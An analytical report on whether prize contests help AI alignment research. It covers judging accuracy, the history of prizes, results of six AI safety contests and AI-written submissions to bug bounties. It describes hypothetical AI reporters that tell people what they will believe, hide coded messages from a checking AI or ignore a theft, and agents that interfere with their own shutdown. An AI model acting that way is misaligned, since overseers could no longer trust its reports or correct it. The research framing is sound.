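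The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time. The rest did no better than guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, guessing alone can produce scores from about 40 to 60 percent, so the differences between the models are weak evidence that one is better than another.

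These percentages measure agreement with another expert's opinion, so entering them directly in the table as a jury's accuracy would be a mistake. Nobody carried out the proposed research to see which opinion was right, and experts who share a mistaken theory will agree with one another even though they are all wrong.

Agreement can also understate accuracy. If two equally accurate judges make unrelated errors, the correlation between their scores is the square of their accuracy. Two judges with an accuracy of 0.31 would therefore have scores that correlate at about 0.1, and they would agree on 53 percent of pairs. So the researchers who agreed only 53 percent of the time when working alone may each have been right 60 percent of the time, or they may have known almost nothing and shared a slight prejudice. Even if their errors were unrelated, chance variation in the 370 comparisons behind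 the 53 percent means that individual accuracy could be anywhere from zero to about 0.5.

The selection of pairs matters just as much. The formula assumes two entries chosen at random, whereas the 77 percent comes from pairs that someone had found easy to separate. A jury also has to judge close pairs, and the leading entries in a contest are often close. When Baig and colleagues looked at answers to different questions that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least one point apart, instead of two, agreement was 64 percent. This comparison is nearer to a real jury's task, though it still leaves out the less confident judgements. A jury with 64 percent accuracy would do as well with 233 entries as a perfect judge does with five.

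A single AI system wrote all the study's proposals, and they had passed several rounds of filtering before anyone scored them, so they probably differed less in quality than entries to an open call would. This made judging them harder than judging an open call. Researchers might do much better at separating a competent proposal from a hopeless one.

Judges might also do better with more time. A commenter on the forum post announcing *TASTE* estimated that each researcher spent about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, which is half what the Sydney jury could give each entry. In the recorded discussions, about 17 percent of the disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, 9 percent because one did not know of earlier work, and 6 percent because both found the text confusing. More time to read carefully and look up earlier work could settle most disagreements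 of these three kinds.

But 23 percent came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would carry over to new situations or how future AI systems would behave, and another 21 percent came from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. Settling a disagreement about future systems requires an experiment rather than longer reading, and the systems needed to test the most important disagreements in alignment may not exist yet.

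### Could AI models do the judging?

The model scores in *TASTE* are discouraging for an organiser who wants an AI model to sort thousands of entries. The models did worse when both proposals answered the same question, as entries to an open call always do. They tended to favour the proposal that stuck more closely to the question's wording, although they were instructed not to. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on such pairs by 17 percentage points, but there were only 18 of these pairs. Some models' stated probabilities also changed by as much as 25 points when the order of the two proposals was reversed.

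*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) reports a similar gap for scientific proposals in general. AI judges' rankings matched a human panel's less well than individual human reviewers' rankings did. Some models gave scores close to the panel's average but ranked the proposals differently, and a contest organiser needs the ranking. The models came closest to human judgement on clarity and detail, and were further from it on novelty and feasibility, which matter more for choosing a research idea.

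*TASTE* counted an answer as correct only if it agreed with the researchers, so when a model and the researchers disagreed, nobody could tell which was wrong. *TastyBench* tried to avoid relying on expert opinion by asking models to predict how quickly papers would collect citations. The models did badly at this too, but *TastyBench* suggests that citation speed may be a flawed measure. It is only a proxy, since a fashionable paper can collect citations quickly without being right.

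### Novelty and overload

Averaging several judges' scores partly cancels random errors but does not remove a bias the judges share. Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and Riedl looked for such a bias in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). They ran a real grant competition at a research university, assigned reviewers to proposals at random and collected 2,130 reviews. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise.

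In ordinary grant review, the experts or the funder choose which proposals each expert reads. This study assigned proposals at random, so the novel ones can't have scored low because they went to the strictest reviewers. The low scores may still have been partly deserved, since new ideas fail more often than variations on old ones and the study compared scores, not research results.

The bias still matters to an organiser who wants the best entry. In the imaginary contest described earlier, the best outsider's entry was worth 83 and the best insider's 75. If the judges take ten points off everything unfamiliar, they score the two entries 73 and 75 and give the prize to the insider. The organiser could probably have got that entry by privately inviting specialists, without running an open call.

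Judges tend to be hard on work in their own field, which complicates the choice of jury. Specialists notice faults that others miss, and those faults may be real. But if a jury has, for example, one specialist in monitoring AI systems and several people from other fields, monitoring proposals may lose marks because someone on the jury understands them. Having both a specialist and a non-specialist score each entry would at least treat the entries equally.

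A large number of entries can make the choice of winner worse. In *Distant Search, Narrow Attention* (2015), Piezunka and Dahlander studied about 105,000 suggestions from the public to more than 900 organisations. The organisations asked for outside ideas but were more likely to take up familiar ones. This preference was stronger when they received many suggestions, apparently because people with too much to read fall back on what they already know.

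If so, the number of entries affects judging accuracy, though the simple model assumes the two are independent. Increasing the entries from 100 to 233 raises the expected maximum by 11 percent. A fall in judging accuracy from 0.50 to 0.45 cancels that gain, and a larger fall produces a worse winner than the smaller contest would have. A jury that receives twice as many entries as it expected should therefore get more judges or more time, even if that delays the prize.

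### How often prizes produce anything usable

Famous contests give a misleading idea of the odds because writers on prizes choose examples that succeeded. They choose the longitude reward because it led to the marine chronometer, and the Sydney competition because it led to the Opera House. Boudreau and colleagues introduce their study with two other successes. Filippo Brunelleschi, a goldsmith and clockmaker, won the right to build the dome of Florence cathedral after an open contest in 1418, and a Canadian mining company's contest found 44 new places to dig for gold. In *Inventing Prizes*, the economic historian Khan counts the longitude reward among several standard anecdotes that she considers potentially misleading as case studies.

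One correction is to count similar attempts along with the famous one. Three earlier foreign rewards for longitude failed, so the success rate for that problem was one in four. The British reward also had the advantage of coming last, when clocks and astronomical tables had improved. None of Jørn Utzon's seven competition wins before Sydney had led to a building.

Organisers who publish many problems give better evidence. Going by the success rates at InnoCentive and NASA, a well-run open call on a technical problem might succeed between a fifth and a third of the time. The rate for alignment is probably lower, because clear criteria would be hard to state, but these data don't show how much lower.

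A precise target and a large prize do not guarantee a winner. In 2007 the XPRIZE Foundation, which had awarded the prize for a private spacecraft three years earlier, announced the Google Lunar XPRIZE, which offered $20 million to the first privately funded team to land a robot on the moon, drive it 500 metres and send back pictures. The foundation extended the deadline several times and closed the competition in 2018 without awarding the main prize. SpaceIL, an Israeli finalist, launched its lander the following year, but it crashed on the moon.

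The criteria for success were clear for the moon prize. The teams failed to raise enough money and finish the engineering in time, so better judges would not have helped. The Longitude Prize launched in 2014 did produce a winner, but it took ten years. A count of successful prizes in 2023 would have left it out, just as a count in 1734 would have left out the original longitude prize. Any success rate therefore depends on how long the organiser can wait, and small contests that close after a few months will miss slow solutions.

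The largest historical studies examine whether prizes increase invention, rather than how good the winning entries are. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, by Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, uses data on awards made between 1839 and 1939 by the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which held competitive trials at its annual shows. Prizes attracted many more entries, especially when the society offered its gold medal, and patents increased as well.

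The effects persisted during the part of the period when the society followed a fixed rotation of prize categories and so could not favour fields where inventors were already busy. Brunt and colleagues also found that inventors were not merely moving from one kind of machine to another, and that medals mattered more than money. This is the best evidence that prizes work. However, it concerns farm machines, which the judges could try out at the show, and an increase in entries and patents does not show what share of the prizes led to a machine that farmers used.

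The Royal Society of Arts offered thousands of prizes between 1750 and 1850, with less encouraging results. At first it refused to reward patented inventions. *Prestige and Profit* matched the society's prizes with patent records and found that people with commercially valuable inventions usually patented them and stayed away from the prizes, so the society had to choose mostly from less valuable inventions.

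Losing entries of that kind lowers the quality of the winner much more than losing entries at random. Suppose the best 5 percent of ideas never reach a contest because their owners have something better to do with them. With 100 entries from everyone else, the expected best falls from 2.5 standard deviations above the average to about 1.6, almost the same drop as cutting the number of entries from 100 to ten. Few alignment researchers have an invention to patent, but those with the strongest ideas can often get a job at an AI company or a grant to pursue them, and may see no reason to wait for a jury's decision.

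## What AI safety contests have received and rewarded

Organisers have run open contests on AI safety problems since 2017. The six contests in the table drew about 940 entries, 79 of which won prizes, not counting honourable mentions.

| Contest | Question | Prize money | Entries | Awards | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, November 2017 to December 2018 | Any new idea about aligning AI that is smarter than people | $60,000 | About 99 in four rounds | 17 | The organisers' subjective judgement |
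| Eliciting latent knowledge, January to February 2022 | How to train an AI to report honestly what it knows | $274,000 | 197 | 32, plus 24 honourable mentions | The organisers looked for a counterexample to each proposal |
| AI Alignment Awards, late 2022 to May 2023 | How to stop an AI learning the wrong goal, or resisting shutdown | About $66,000 | 118 | 7, plus 5 honourable mentions | Alignment researchers, in two rounds |
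| AI Worldviews Contest, March to May 2023 | How soon AI will match people, and how likely a catastrophe is | $225,000 | 135 | 6 | An anonymous panel of the funder's staff |
| SafeBench, March 2024 to February 2025 | New tests that measure or reduce risks from AI | $250,000 | Nearly 100 | 8 | A panel |
| Misalignment Bounty, August to September 2025 | Reproducible examples of AI agents pursuing unintended goals | $3,750 | 295 | 9 | An AI model screened the entries and people chose the winners |

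The first four contests closed by 2023, when the field was smaller and AI systems were much weaker, so they are better evidence of how such contests work than of what entries a new contest would attract today.

Between 3 and 17 percent of entries won, depending on the contest. Most of the organisers had promised to reward the best entries they received, so these percentages are not success rates like InnoCentive's. No alignment contest produced anything its organisers called a solution.

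Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran the AI Alignment Prize on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of alignment, with funding from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2017) offered $5,000 for new ideas posted online within two months. After more than 40 entries arrived, the three tripled the prize money and opened another round (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018, *Announcement*).

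| Round | Length | Entries | Awards | Prize money | Money per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 months | Over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | About $375 |
| 2 | 2.5 months | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3 | 2.5 months | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| 4 | 5.5 months | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

Entries fell by three-quarters while the money per entry rose fivefold, and the organisers stopped. (LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* puts the total at $50,000, but the sums it lists for the four rounds add up to $60,000.)

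AI Alignment Awards set two narrower problems. The first was goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The second was how to design an AI that people can always shut down. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended a $75,000 grant for the second problem.

Open Philanthropy's own contest asked for essays on one of two probabilities. The first was that somebody would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks as cheaply as people, by 2043. The second was that losing control of AGI would lead to an existential catastrophe, if somebody developed it by 2070. The contest replaced a larger one by the Future Fund, which collapsed before paying. Open Philanthropy (2023) gave two-thirds of the marks for changing a judge's beliefs and one-third for clarifying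 the concepts. The judges' own estimates of the risk of catastrophe ran from about 5 to 50 percent, so an essay that changed one judge's beliefs might only have confirmed another's. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, admitted that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners.

The two most recently completed contests rewarded entries that judges could run. One of them, SafeBench, awarded prizes for benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems (*USD250k in prizes SafeBench competition announcement*). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports that the judges considered, among other things, how clearly each benchmark assessed safety.

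*Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) lists eight criteria for the bounty's entries. An example had to be likely to spread among the public, within the abilities of present or imminent AI, threatening in a way non-experts would grasp, and harmful or unethical in its outcome. It also had to be new, plausible, explainable in two or three sentences, and produced without contrived prompting. Three of these criteria concern how the public would react, so the winners were not necessarily the examples that mattered most to researchers.

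One bounty entry won $1,000, three won $500 each and five won $250 each. The prizes came to less than $13 per entry submitted, compared with about $1,390 in the latent-knowledge contest, which drew fewer entries. Evidently the amount of prize money does not determine how many people enter, though an entry to the bounty may also have taken much less work.

The Inter-AI Morality Prize is still taking entries. According to Cambridge Digital Minds, the judges will read entries without names attached and assess their originality, usefulness, rigour, clarity and relevance. There are three prizes, worth $32,500 in total. Most of the earlier contests only paid the winners, but entrants to this one can also attach a plan of up to 300 words for further research. The organisers expect to fund some of these plans with $10,000 to $300,000 each, including plans from entrants who don't win.

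### The latent-knowledge contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, wanted ideas that nobody could yet test.

Its problem starts with an AI guarding a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses video from a camera to predict what the camera will show next. A thief could take the diamond and cover the camera with a screen that shows the diamond still in place. The predictor's internal state may well reflect the theft, but its only output is a prediction of more video with the diamond in it. So the designers want to train a second part, the reporter, to read that internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

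They can train the reporter only on questions whose answers people know, and it could answer them all correctly in two ways. It could translate the information in the predictor into ordinary language, which ARC calls direct translation. Or it could give the answer that a person watching the video would believe, which ARC calls human simulation. Both reporters score equally well in training because they give the same answers whenever people are right. They differ when people have been fooled, which is when an honest answer matters most. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives the example of asking a chatbot whether it is now completely honest. An honest chatbot would answer yes, but so would one that has learned to say whatever people are likely to believe.

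Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* asked for a training method that would produce the direct translator even in the worst case anyone could imagine. ARC judged each proposal by looking for a counterexample, a concrete description of a possible world and predictor for which the method would produce a dishonest reporter. It had already published the counterexamples that defeated its own attempts. A proposal won at least $5,000 if it survived all of those and ARC had to think of a new one. ARC offered $50,000 for an idea it had not considered that was also either sufficiently promising or took a new idea to break, but the largest prize it paid was $20,000.

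Some entrants noticed that a human simulator gives identical answers about any two situations that look the same on camera, while a direct translator does not. They proposed rewarding reporters for varied answers. ARC countered with a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many stories that fit the video. Its answers vary widely but are still not the truth. This counterexample was already on the list, so the best of these proposals received only honourable mentions.

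The most popular winning idea was to reward the reporter when its answers helped a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Random answers would not obviously help, but a reporter could pass the second AI coded messages through its choice of words. Entrants who foresaw this took away that choice and required the answers to be consistent with one another. ARC then had to imagine a reporter that hides its code in details nobody can check against the video, such as events on the dark side of the moon, and it paid these entrants because this was a new assumption about the world.

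*ELK First Round Contest Winners*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a method based on continuity proposed by Sam Marks, who won $20,000. In a series of thefts, the screen might go up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the video and a viewer notices nothing. At that point the human simulator switches abruptly from reporting a theft to reporting a safe diamond, although this theft is almost the same as the one before. The direct translator gives nearly the same answer for both, so a penalty for abrupt changes should favour honesty. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the text but reverses its meaning, so with this predictor the direct translator may be the one whose answers change abruptly.

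I think this was a better way to judge untested ideas than asking experts which proposal they preferred. The researchers in *TASTE* barely agreed with one another when they worked alone, and an entrant has little basis for disputing a preference. Anyone who understands the problem can follow a counterexample, dispute it or try to repair it.

But the method can only count against a proposal. One that survives may be sound, or ARC's staff may not have thought about it for long enough. The counterexamples were also imagined cases rather than experiments. ARC acknowledged that such cases "may or may not come up in practice", and it was unsure whether the one it used against proposals to compress the predictor's state was computationally possible. The worst-case standard could also reject an idea that would work in most realistic cases and might be useful to a developer.

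The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote in *ELK prize results* that it was pleasantly surprised by the number and quality of the submissions. Several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most entrants had explored approaches it had already considered, and the proposals converged more than it had expected. ARC also admitted that its standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest, and warned that failing to win was not a consistent sign of a poor idea.

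The convergence matters because similar entries add less than independent ones, as the earlier model shows. ARC sorted about 90 percent of the submissions into roughly 16 families. If each family counts as a single attempt, the expected best entry is about 1.8 standard deviations above the average, instead of 2.7 for 197 independent attempts. This exaggerates the loss, since proposals within a family differed in quality. A likely cause of the convergence is that everyone had learned the problem from the same technical report, which explained at length how ARC thought about it. Newcomers need such an explanation to take part, but it probably also steers them towards ideas the organisers have already had.

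### Who won

The four contests that rewarded written ideas named 64 winners. Three people won in two contests each, so the table covers 61 people. It leaves out one anonymous winner and Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board and could not receive a prize. It counts people as already in alignment research if they held a position at an institute that worked on alignment or had earlier work in the field on record.

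| Contest | Named winners | Already in alignment research | In a nearby field | Known to be new | Cannot be classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize | 14 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 32 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| AI Alignment Awards | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| AI Worldviews Contest | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 64 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 48 |

Three-quarters of the winners cannot be classified, mostly because ARC and Open Philanthropy announced names without occupations. Newcomers may have won despite the column of zeros, because they are harder to identify than people with a research post or an earlier prize on record. It is unknown how many of the 48 were established researchers.

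The AI Alignment Prize has the best records. Its organisers gave winners' affiliations for the first two rounds. Some winners came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Future of Humanity Institute, the Foundational Research Institute, DeepMind and the Australian National University. The organisers listed three others as unaffiliated, which could mean either beginners or long-standing amateurs. One of the three, Alex Mennen, recalled having one of his ideas at a summer AI fellowship before the prize existed.

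At least $40,000 of the $60,000 went to people already in the field. Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, both of MIRI, each won or shared a prize in three of the four rounds. Plenty of amateurs also entered. The replies to the first announcement include proposals to raise an AI in a simulated world until it is as good as Gandhi, and to teach a computer to love. So a lack of newcomers does not explain why people already in the field won most of the money, at least in the first round.

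A commenter on the fourth-round *Announcement* by Mowshowitz and Slepnev wrote that none of the winners seemed to have had a full-time project outside alignment. Alexander Turner, who won in the last two rounds, replied that he had. He had been researching computational molecule design and finishing his coursework, and had worked on his entry for perhaps five to ten hours a week. Turner is the clearest case of a winner from another technical field, though he had already been preparing an application to an AI safety research centre.

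AI Alignment Awards tried hardest to reach beginners. Its announcement called people who had never done alignment research "our main target audience". But at least half the people named in *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* had done such research. Thane Ruthenis had won in the latent-knowledge contest the year before, and a team of four submitted a substantial paper on how language models behave. One of the four, Ethan Perez, advised the contest, so the organisers gave the prize money to the other three.

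### New ideas, recruits and clearer problems

A contest can produce a new idea, bring someone into the field, or improve everyone's understanding of the problem. There is little evidence that contests produce new ideas.

Garrabrant won the opening round for a classification of the ways pursuing a proxy target can go wrong. He later said that 20 percent of it had sat in his drafts for months and that he would probably not have finished it without the prize. A shorter version was already online. So the contest got him to write up an existing idea. This was still useful, because a collaborator soon helped him turn it into a formal paper, and he credited the prize with starting him writing in public. Kosoy also thought that without the prize her account of her research programme would have appeared much later or not at all.

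In a comment on the second-round results (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018), a reader objected to giving first prize to a 67-page paper that its authors must have started before the round opened. The funder replied that he wanted people who do good alignment work to have plenty of money, and that a rule against rewarding work already under way would force every winner to pretend the prize had made the difference. He was right about the rule, but without it a prize can go to work that would have been done anyway, so the quality of the winners is poor evidence of what the contest caused.

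The same doubt applies to SafeBench. One first prize of $50,000 went to AgentDojo, which tests whether AI agents stay useful and secure under attack. According to Invariant Labs' *Invariant Research wins first prize of Center for AI Safety competition* (2025), the company had built it with ETH Zurich as part of their joint research and released it the year before.

The latent-knowledge problem remained unsolved after the contest. The Alignment Research Center later published a paper on formalising the presumption of independence, an open problem it called central to its approach. That topic is not among the families of proposals in the contest results.

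Open Philanthropy got less than it had hoped for by its own main criterion. In the comments under *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft wrote that the winning entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". Open Philanthropy thought the best recent challenge to its views was a forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which was not a contest entry. It gave the institute a separate retrospective award of $75,000, 50% more than either first prize.

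The evidence that prizes recruit people to AI safety is mostly anecdotal. One reader of the first AI Alignment Prize results said he began putting real effort into alignment because serious researchers apparently wanted input from amateurs. A participant in the latent-knowledge contest wrote that junior researchers organised weekend retreats around the problem. The same participant persuaded a friend to come to Berkeley and work on it, and the friend later took a research post at Anthropic. These accounts come from people who cared enough to write about the experience, so they can't be used to estimate how many entrants stayed in the field. It is also hard to tell what difference a prize made to someone who was already applying for jobs.

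Ryan Carey, a winner in the fourth round of the AI Alignment Prize, did keep working on the subject of his entry, corrigibility, which is whether an AI lets people correct it. Five years later, in a comment on Akash's *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023), he described a new paper in which he argued that corrigibility is not quite the right target. He proposed a different condition for safe shutdown, which requires, among other things, that the AI obey an instruction to shut down.

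The best-documented gains from these contests are clearer statements of problems. Elliott Thornley won the largest prize in AI Alignment Awards for two theorems about agents that have to shut down on request without trying to cause or prevent the request. Roughly, the theorems imply that the more useful such an agent is, the more situations in which it will try to interfere with the shutdown button. He treated each of the theorems' assumptions as something that could be dropped to avoid this result, and chose an approach based on a preferential gap.

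An agent has a preferential gap between two outcomes if it prefers neither, and would still prefer neither if one were slightly better. If it has such gaps between being shut down early and being shut down late, it has no reason to give anything up to get one rather than the other. Thornley suggested training agents to have these gaps by putting them in the same situation repeatedly and rewarding them for balanced choices. He called the training method speculative. Nate Soares, the judge who commented on the entry, called it "a great start".

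Maximilian Snyder won with a proof that two reasonable requirements for an agent that might be shut down conflict. First, if two options carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent should choose the one that serves its goal better on average. Second, if one option serves the goal better whether or not shutdown happens, the agent should choose it, even if the options carry different chances of shutdown. The second requirement keeps the agent from sacrificing part of its goal to make shutdown more or less likely.

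| Option | Chance of shutdown | Points towards the goal if shut down | Points if not shut down | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 2 | 9.2 |
| B | 90% | 2 | 10 | 2.8 |
| C | 10% | 1 | 9 | 8.2 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 3 | 3.8 |

The first requirement means the agent must prefer A to B, because the chance of shutdown is the same and A has the higher average. The second means it must prefer B to C, because B is a point better in either event. It must also prefer C to D by the first requirement and D to A by the second. Its preferences go in a circle, so it has no best option. Any proposed solution to the shutdown problem must therefore give up one of the two requirements, and a judge can ask which. Soares expected the result to be useful for this purpose.

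An open call on alignment can reward a result like Snyder's with some confidence, because a competent reader can check the proof in an afternoon. Snyder's result does not by itself make any AI system safer.

### Explanations from organisers and entrants

Limited publicity is the simplest explanation for the small number of entries and the success of insiders. Mowshowitz and Slepnev announced their prize on a forum whose readers already followed alignment, and one reader warned that people would forget it without repeated reminders. Another had not realised a blog post could count as an entry. AI Alignment Awards asked its readers to forward the call to student mailing lists and clever friends. Even so, someone congratulating the winners on the same forum had never heard of the competition.

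Publicity of this kind reaches people who are socially close to the field. But this cannot explain why entries to the AI Alignment Prize fell, because more people knew about the prize by the fourth round than at the start. Slepnev thought the novelty had worn off and the prize offered too little money and prestige. He also thought a much larger sum would mostly attract bad entries.

The winners discouraged some readers. One felt in the second round that the winning entries were more polished than anything he could realistically produce, and he guessed that about 30 people had tried once and given up for the same reason. Another stopped paying attention because the money seemed to go to people who would have done the work anyway. If these two were typical, rewarding the best work put off the newcomers whom the organisers also wanted. A third reader thought the organisers had given up too soon,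 because people need to see more than a year of reliable prizes before they will plan their work around them.

Specialised vocabulary was a bigger obstacle in the latent-knowledge contest. ARC's rules described nine features that a counterexample might have, using terms such as "ontology mismatch" and "Bayes net", and linked to a long report for the explanations. ARC encouraged basic questions and promised to answer them. That must have helped, but it was most useful to people who had already decided to spend days on the problem.

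The choice of judges may also have put off established machine-learning researchers. Two researchers in the field complained that the four announced judges for AI Alignment Awards had hardly published at its main conferences, and that established researchers would be suspicious of large prizes combined with subjective criteria. The organisers replied that they had chosen people who had thought hard about these particular problems, and that established researchers were not their main audience. Another commenter, who had worked on corrigibility, considered its technical side mostly solved and volunteered to judge. An outsider could not have learned from this exchange what a good entry would have to add.

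Several people blamed short deadlines. A possible entrant commenting on *Prizes for ELK proposals* wanted to spread the work over a couple of weeks because of other commitments. Turner had thought about his first winning entry on and off for months, which a newcomer could not do in a two-month round. When Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) reported only 12 participants in the third round, they suspected that two and a half months had been too short. They more than doubled the time and got ten entries. The latent-knowledge contest and the Misalignment Bounty received far more in five or six weeks. A longer deadline may still improve the entries, or allow people to enter who have to learn the subject first, but nothing in these contests suggests that it increases the number of entries.

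The organisers may also have waited for entrants when they should have recruited them. Austin, a commenter on OscarD's post about AI safety prizes, argues that supporters of prizes overestimate the importance of a large prize pool and underestimate the importance of seeking out possible entrants, making it easy to take part and giving fast feedback. The Misalignment Bounty fits his claim about money. ARC's contest fits his claim about feedback, since its staff offered to read rough outlines and say whether they were on track. But ARC also offered much more money than Mowshowitz and Slepnev, who gave feedback on early entries too, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the feedback from that of the prizes.

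## Entries written by AI systems

The AI Alignment Prize ended after its fourth round drew only ten entries. A similar contest today could draw too many, because a language model can write a plausible alignment proposal in minutes.

The work of writing an entry used to discourage people who didn't expect to win. Entrants usually know something about how good their ideas are, and the effort gave them a reason to keep the weak ones to themselves. If a proposal takes 40 hours and the writer values their time at $50 an hour, entering costs $2,000. With a prize of $10,000, that makes financial sense only for someone who thinks they have more than a 20 percent chance of winning. If a model does the writing and the whole attempt costs $5, any chance above 1 in 2,000 is enough. Effort was never a perfect filter, since it did not stop people writing to the longitude commissioners about perpetual motion,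 and it kept out people with a good idea but no free time.

The time needed to judge proposals has not fallen to the same extent. If a jury spends two hours on each proposal, 200 proposals take 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work for one person, and 5,000 take 10,000 hours, or about five years. A jury with only 400 hours for 5,000 proposals would have less than five minutes for each.

### What happened to bug bounties

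Software projects have met this problem in their bug bounties, open calls that pay anyone who reports a genuine security flaw. The best-documented case is curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on phones, cars and televisions. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, counts 87 confirmed flaws and more than $100,000 in rewards between 2019 and January 2026, when the project stopped paying. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell from more than 15 percent in earlier years to less than 5 percent in 2025.

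Stenberg (2025) estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* that each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours each. If 15 percent of reports identified a real flaw, the team spent 10 to 80 person-hours for each one. If only 5 percent did, it spent 30 to 240.

Obvious AI fabrications, which programmers call slop, made up only about a fifth of the reports in the first half of 2025. That much slop alone would have lowered the success rate from 15 percent to 12, so something else must have lowered it further. Stenberg suspects that AI had also misled many of the people whose reports looked human, and that earlier researchers had already found the easy flaws.

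Ending the payments reduced the number of reports at first. But by April reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the genuine share was back to 15 to 16 percent, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Nearly all the reporters were using AI. The loss of the reward may have put off some of the worst reporters, but AI tools also improved over those months, and curl's figures are not enough to separate the two effects.

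Better reports did not ease the team's workload. In the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) said that a fabricated crash in a function that does not exist is fairly quick to dismiss, whereas a detailed and accurate report can take hours or days to assess. Several people using the same tools also report the same flaw. The project refused all reports throughout July 2026, and in October it received about ten a day for several days. Good AI-written proposals might likewise take up more of an alignment jury's time than bad ones.

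Other organisers have had similar trouble. In March 2026 Google began requiring stronger proof for some reports to its open-source bounty, such as an automated test that reproduces the flaw (CSO Online, 2026). In October it stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products. It explained that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Submissions to Bugcrowd, which runs bounties for other companies, more than quadrupled in three weeks, and most were wrong or of low quality (Computing, *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*).

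The rise in submissions has been uneven, however. At HackerOne, a rival platform, submissions rose 76 percent in the year to March, but the share that were valid stayed at about 25 percent, according to *ai generated bug reports overwhelm bug bounty programs*, a summary of Financial Times reporting. If those figures are right, its clients also received about 76 percent more valid reports. In 2025, curl's bounty program was overwhelmed, but comparable projects that also paid for reports, such as Ruby and Rails, saw no meaningful increase.

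A large number of entries is less of a problem when a computer can score them. In 2026 OpenAI ran Parameter Golf, a contest to train the best small language model within fixed limits on its size and training time. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions in eight weeks from over 1,000 people, the vast majority of whom mentioned using AI agents. On some days hundreds arrived. Many submissions were small changes to the leading entries, and when an entry that broke the rules scored well, other people's agents sometimes copied it. OpenAI still reproduced every record-breaking result on its main leaderboard, because it only had to run the programs again.

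### Remedies and whom they exclude

Organisers have tried or considered many replacements for effort as a filter. LWN, a news site for free-software developers, lists several that failed at curl.

| Remedy | Experience so far | Whom it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Entry fee or refundable deposit | Stenberg rejected it because of refunds, disputes and international payments | People with little money or no easy way to pay |
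| No reward | curl's reports fell, then rose to record levels | People who need pay for their work |
| Declaring any use of AI | Worked for three or four reports at curl, then people stopped admitting it | Honest users of AI, if the organiser rejects their entries |
| Bans and reputation scores | People opened new accounts | Newcomers, if the organiser demands a record |
| Limit per person | curl allows each contributor two open proposals for code changes at a time | People with several good ideas |
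| Proof with the entry | Google required it for some reports, but later closed that part of its bounty anyway | People who cannot build or test their idea |
| Automatic screening | OpenAI used a bot to flag entries for people to check | People whose ideas look odd to the screening model |

A deposit suits a contest better than it suits curl, whose maintainers want to hear about every real flaw. An entry with one chance in 2,000 of winning $10,000 is worth $5 on average, so hardly anyone would risk a $50 deposit on it. An entry with a 5 percent chance is worth $500, so its entrant would risk the deposit. The organiser could refund everyone whose entry the judges consider serious. But $50 is several days' wages in some countries, and a newcomer with an unfamiliar idea cannot be sure the judges will take it seriously.

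Per-person entry limits are cheaper to run, but they work only if the organiser can tell people apart. Checking identities would stop one person from entering under twenty names, but not 5,000 people from each sending one machine-written proposal.

Automatic screening saves the most time. Suppose ten of the 5,000 proposals are good, and a screening program wrongly rejects one of them but also removes 90 percent of the rest. The jury would then read 508 proposals in about 1,000 hours instead of 10,000. That is still two and a half times the original workload, and the rejected proposal may have been the best one. In *TASTE*, most AI models did no better than guessing when they compared competent safety proposals, so an organiser should use them only to remove duplicates, incomplete entries and proposals on the wrong subject.

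Since 26 October 2026, the curl team has also handled all but the most serious reports in public so that anyone can help assess them (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). A contest that did the same would let entrants copy one another before the deadline.

### Why 5,000 entries may contain only a few ideas

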